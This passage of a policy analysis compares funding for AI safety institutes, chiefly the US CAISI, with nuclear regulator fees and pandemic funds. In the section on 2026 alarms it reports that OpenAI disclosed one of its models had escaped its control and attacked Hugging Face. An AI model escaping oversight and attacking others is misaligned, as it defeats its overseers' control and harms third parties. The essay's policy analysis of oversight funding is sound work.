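The American centre, CAISI, has far less money. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute until the commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called its first $10 million "a strong down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. In March 2024 NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Public Knowledge (2025), but Congress extended the existing arrangements through fiscal 2025 and gave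 CAISI another $10 million in 2026.

Even CAISI's $10 million is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that came with the 2026 budget, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The loan came from a federal fund for modernising technology, which is a poor way to pay for permanent posts.

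CAISI has no law of its own either. Congress can cut its appropriation, and the commerce secretary can reorganise it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that NIST's leaders control about 70% of the agency's main research account and suggests that they move some of it to CAISI. Leaders less supportive of CAISI could also move money out.

The EU AI Office has a stronger legal position. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to supervise companies that build general-purpose models, which it does through the office. The Commission would still have that duty if the office closed. The office's funding is harder to trace because the Commission pays its staff, more than 125 people in 2025, from general budgets and buys some tests from outside contractors. The European Parliament and national governments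 set those budgets each year, within a seven-year ceiling that expires in 2027. The Commission could also quietly weaken the office by moving its staff elsewhere.

### Alarm without a surge

After an outbreak, Congress has usually voted emergency money within months. AI caused two comparable alarms in 2026. The first followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Institute for Progress describes as markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and officials summoned the heads of banks. The second came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

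The day after that disclosure, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of both parties agreed. But Congress passed a temporary budget that kept agencies at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, as Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) reports. In November lawmakers were still negotiating full-year funding, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

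The White House has asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It wrote that request before the spring alarm. The increase would come as NIST's laboratory funding falls from $844 million to $729 million under the request, or to $725 million under the House's version, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). They put CAISI's share at $28 million and do not explain the small difference.

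### Gifts from foundations and companies

Private donors pay for much of the research that these public bodies draw on. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single round of grants for technical safety research, four times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

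A foundation can ignore elections and wait years for results, but it may depend on a single source of money. The FTX Future Fund promised well over $100 million in 2022 for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. Its money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, and researchers who had planned around its grants lost them within days.

AI companies also contribute. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a safety research fund of just over $10 million with several philanthropists. OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme run by the British institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Support from Microsoft and others brought the project's total to more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

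The Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a charity similar to the CDC Foundation to support NIST with gifts from companies and philanthropists. Such a charity could pay for fellowships quickly, but it would be a risky way to pay for testing. The most likely corporate donors include the companies whose models CAISI tests, and they could stop giving after an unwelcome report.

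### Proposals in Congress

Most of the American proposals for steadier funding would raise the amount Congress may appropriate each year. Only one of those in the table also includes fees.

| Proposal | Amount | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Passed the House science committee in June |
| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
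| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Discussion draft, June |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million a year | Recommendation |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the $20 million in his own bill insufficient. He withdrew a larger figure because nobody yet knew the right one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also supported an increase but worried that it would endanger the bill's progress. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not guarantee it any money, because it only authorises later appropriations.

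The Institute for Progress based its $84 million estimate on CAISI's assigned tasks. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing the findings and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. These tasks total $52 million, and the other $32 million would cover managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the White House's request.

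The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. That figure looks too high, because British public spending totals about £1.35 trillion and US federal spending about $7 trillion, which makes Britain's £66 million equivalent to roughly $340 million. The task-based estimate is a better guide, although its sponsors want a larger CAISI and costed every task on the list.

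Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the fees in their draft Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that CAISI could charge large frontier developers and the private auditors it licenses to inspect them, but gives no rate. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also appropriate $100 million a year, though the summary says that the money is only "authorized".

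Few companies would pay the fees. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as a company with such a model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. With these limits, the usual objection that fees would burden start-ups and universities does not apply.

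A separate dispute over state AI laws may decide what happens to the fees. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, the stage that critics consider most important for safety. Pandemic flu funding had a similar problem in 2007, when Congress attached it to Iraq war bills. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed from the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

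Charging AI companies has been proposed before. A version of California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let a new state office charge developers for its reasonable costs. Amendments removed the office, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. He wanted the tax to share the gains from AI with the public, and the money would not be reserved for safety institutions.

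The EU already charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fee in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the charges stand while the Commission corrected this. If a fee for AI developers had the same cap, a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would pay nothing while it was losing money.

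### How the nuclear industry pays its regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has charged the nuclear industry for most of its costs since the early 1990s. Congress first required the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget, later lowered the share to 90%, and raised it back to about 100% from fiscal 2021, with exceptions for some work, such as preparing rules for new kinds of reactor.

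The NRC sets the fees each year in five steps.

1. Congress votes the agency's budget.
2. The NRC subtracts the exempt work.
3. It estimates how much it will earn from hourly charges, of a little over $300, for reviewing applications and inspecting plants.
4. It divides the remaining cost among groups of licence holders, according to the work each group causes. Within the group of operating power reactors, every reactor pays the same.
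5. It publishes the proposed fees for comment and then issues a final rule.

For power reactors, the yearly fee is

$\text{Fee per reactor} = \dfrac{\text{group's share of the budget} - \text{hourly charges}}{\text{number of reactors}}$

The yearly fee per nuclear reactor has recently been a little over $5 million. If 100 operating reactors must together cover $500 million, the fee is $5 million each. If 20 close and the total stays the same, the fee for each remaining reactor rises to $6.25 million. Reactor closures in the 2010s led to complaints about this, and a 2019 law limited the yearly fee per reactor to about its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation.

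Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, but the fees change the effect of a cut. If Congress takes $50 million from CAISI, it can spend $50 million on something else. If it takes the same amount from the NRC's ordinary work, most of the saving goes to power companies through lower fees. The NRC is therefore an unattractive source of money for other programmes, unlike the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

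Critics have long worried that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is too close to the companies it regulates. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant run past a proposed inspection deadline largely to spare the plant's owner the cost of an early shutdown. Fees do not explain that decision, since the owner had to pay them either way. Hourly billing puts a subtler pressure on the agency, because every extra question costs the applicant money and gives it a reason to complain to Congress about slow reviews.

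A compulsory fee still protects an institution's independence better than a gift. A power company must pay its fee even if it dislikes an inspection, while OpenAI can choose not to renew its donation to the Alignment Project.

Copying the NRC's equal shares would be a mistake for AI. If five companies split CAISI's $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million, which is 3.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.03% for one with $50 billion. A charge proportional to revenue would be fairer. If the five had $100 billion in total revenue, a rate of 0.084% would be enough, and the company with $500 million would pay $420,000.

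### Applying the pandemic designs

An advance appropriation would help CAISI hire. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job at an AI company wants to know that the new post will exist in three years, much as drug companies wanted assurance from BioShield. But Congress could take back unspent money to offset other spending. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI, and its AI staff was equivalent to 67 full-time employees, against 81 authorised posts. If Congress appropriated $300 million for three years at once, much of it might still be unspent when lawmakers needed an offset. Appropriating smaller sums two years ahead would leave less money for them to take back.

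Funding CAISI through permanent law would protect it from late budgets. The Prevention and Public Health Fund's money for fiscal 2027 arrived on time, while CAISI had to wait for Congress to finish the yearly budget. However, the protected money could replace existing funding instead of adding to it, because Congress or NIST could cut the roughly $45 million NIST has for other AI work. A maintenance-of-effort rule, which would require that other funding to be kept up, would guard against this only if Congress accepted the penalty for breaking it.

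Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a secure legal identity but no minimum budget. The French agency EPRUS had the same arrangement and lost more than half of its subsidy. A separate identity does make budget cuts easier to see, so the EU AI Office could benefit from a published budget line.

The base of Finland's levy was shrinking, but the computing that AI developers use is growing quickly, so a fixed charge per operation might soon raise far more than a safety institute needs. Parliament or Congress could instead set the budget first and adjust the rate every year to cover it, as the NRC and the Swiss guarantee funds do. Either way, the levy would miss foreign developers that sell nothing in the country but publish models anyone can download.

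The AI equivalent of a stock-holding duty would require companies to do the work themselves. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire licensed auditors, which would remove some of the cost from CAISI's budget. Duties that nobody checked failed in France and Ontario, so CAISI would need enough staff to check the auditors. It would also help if developers paid into a common fund that assigned their auditors, because an auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

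A reserve fund suits the first weeks after an incident, when an institute may need extra computing, contractors and experts on loan. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar use of a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Like CDC's reserve, such a fund could not pay for a permanent team.

International funding would face the same free-rider problem as the Pandemic Fund, because users everywhere benefit if the British institute finds a dangerous flaw in a model. Having a few governments split the cost of shared tests seems more realistic than a large global fund.

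### An illustration with 100 units

The table applies the losses of three earlier designs to 100 units of funding promised to an AI institute, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The last column assumes that one unit is $1 million a year and each employee costs $350,000, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a technical post including overheads.

| Design | Units left | Employees |
|---|---|---|
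| Promise kept in full | 100 | 286 |
| BioShield, counting only money that stayed in the original account | 59 | 169 |
| BioShield, counting related development as kept | 92 | 263 |
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | 53 | 151 |
| Levy without indexing, in its twentieth year | About 50 | About 143 |

The levy's figure describes only the final year, which is the only reason it appears to do worst. If the levy's value halves at a steady rate over twenty years, it delivers about 72% of what was promised over the whole period. The BioShield and Prevention Fund figures cover ten and fourteen years and are not adjusted for inflation, so the real losses were larger than the table suggests.

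The losses would also feel different to the institute's managers. The Prevention Fund mostly lost increases it had not yet received, so an institute with the same record might never have hired the missing 135 people. BioShield's transfers took money that was already in the account or about to arrive. The range from 59 to 92 depends on what counts as the fund's purpose, and AI institutes are likely to face the same argument. An institute set up to study catastrophic risks could spend its money helping companies adopt AI, and officials could call both AI security.

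### Where the comparison weakens

A government can buy pandemic supplies once and store them for several years, but an AI institute consists mainly of people. Of the 34 posts in NIST's request, about 30 are for scientists, engineers and other specialists, most on salaries of $144,000 or $169,000, and companies can pay them far more. France took years to run down its masks, but a team of testers could leave in a few months. Computing is easier to rent at short notice, so a sensible budget would protect salaries first and keep a reserve for temporary increases in computing.

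Costs may also grow much faster than consumer prices. If the cost of adequate testing rose by 30% a year, Britain's £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £27 million buys in 2026/27, and linking the budget to consumer prices would hardly help. Costs may not grow that fast, since AI systems can already do some of the testing, and the Institute for Progress expects that well-made tests could run for years before they need major changes. Given this uncertainty, a yearly review of what the institute must be able to do would work better than a fixed formula.

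The companies that would pay an AI levy are few and very rich, which makes the money easy to collect but the levy politically fragile. Finnish drivers paid too little to notice, but each AI developer would know exactly what it paid and could afford lobbyists to reduce it. Some of the industry wants a stronger CAISI. A software trade association and the company Workday were among the 26 signatories of a letter asking Congress for more NIST funding, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). But the letter asked for public money, so it is weak evidence that companies would accept a fee.

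AI may never have the long quiet periods in which mask stockpiles were allowed to run down. Companies release new models every few months, and serious incidents may keep the subject in the news. The main threat to an institute's funding could then be a change of government, or constant pressure to deal with the latest incident at the expense of slower research. So far the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has survived a change of administration with a new name and the same $10 million. It can also point to published work in years without a disaster. With the requested budget increase, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without the increase.
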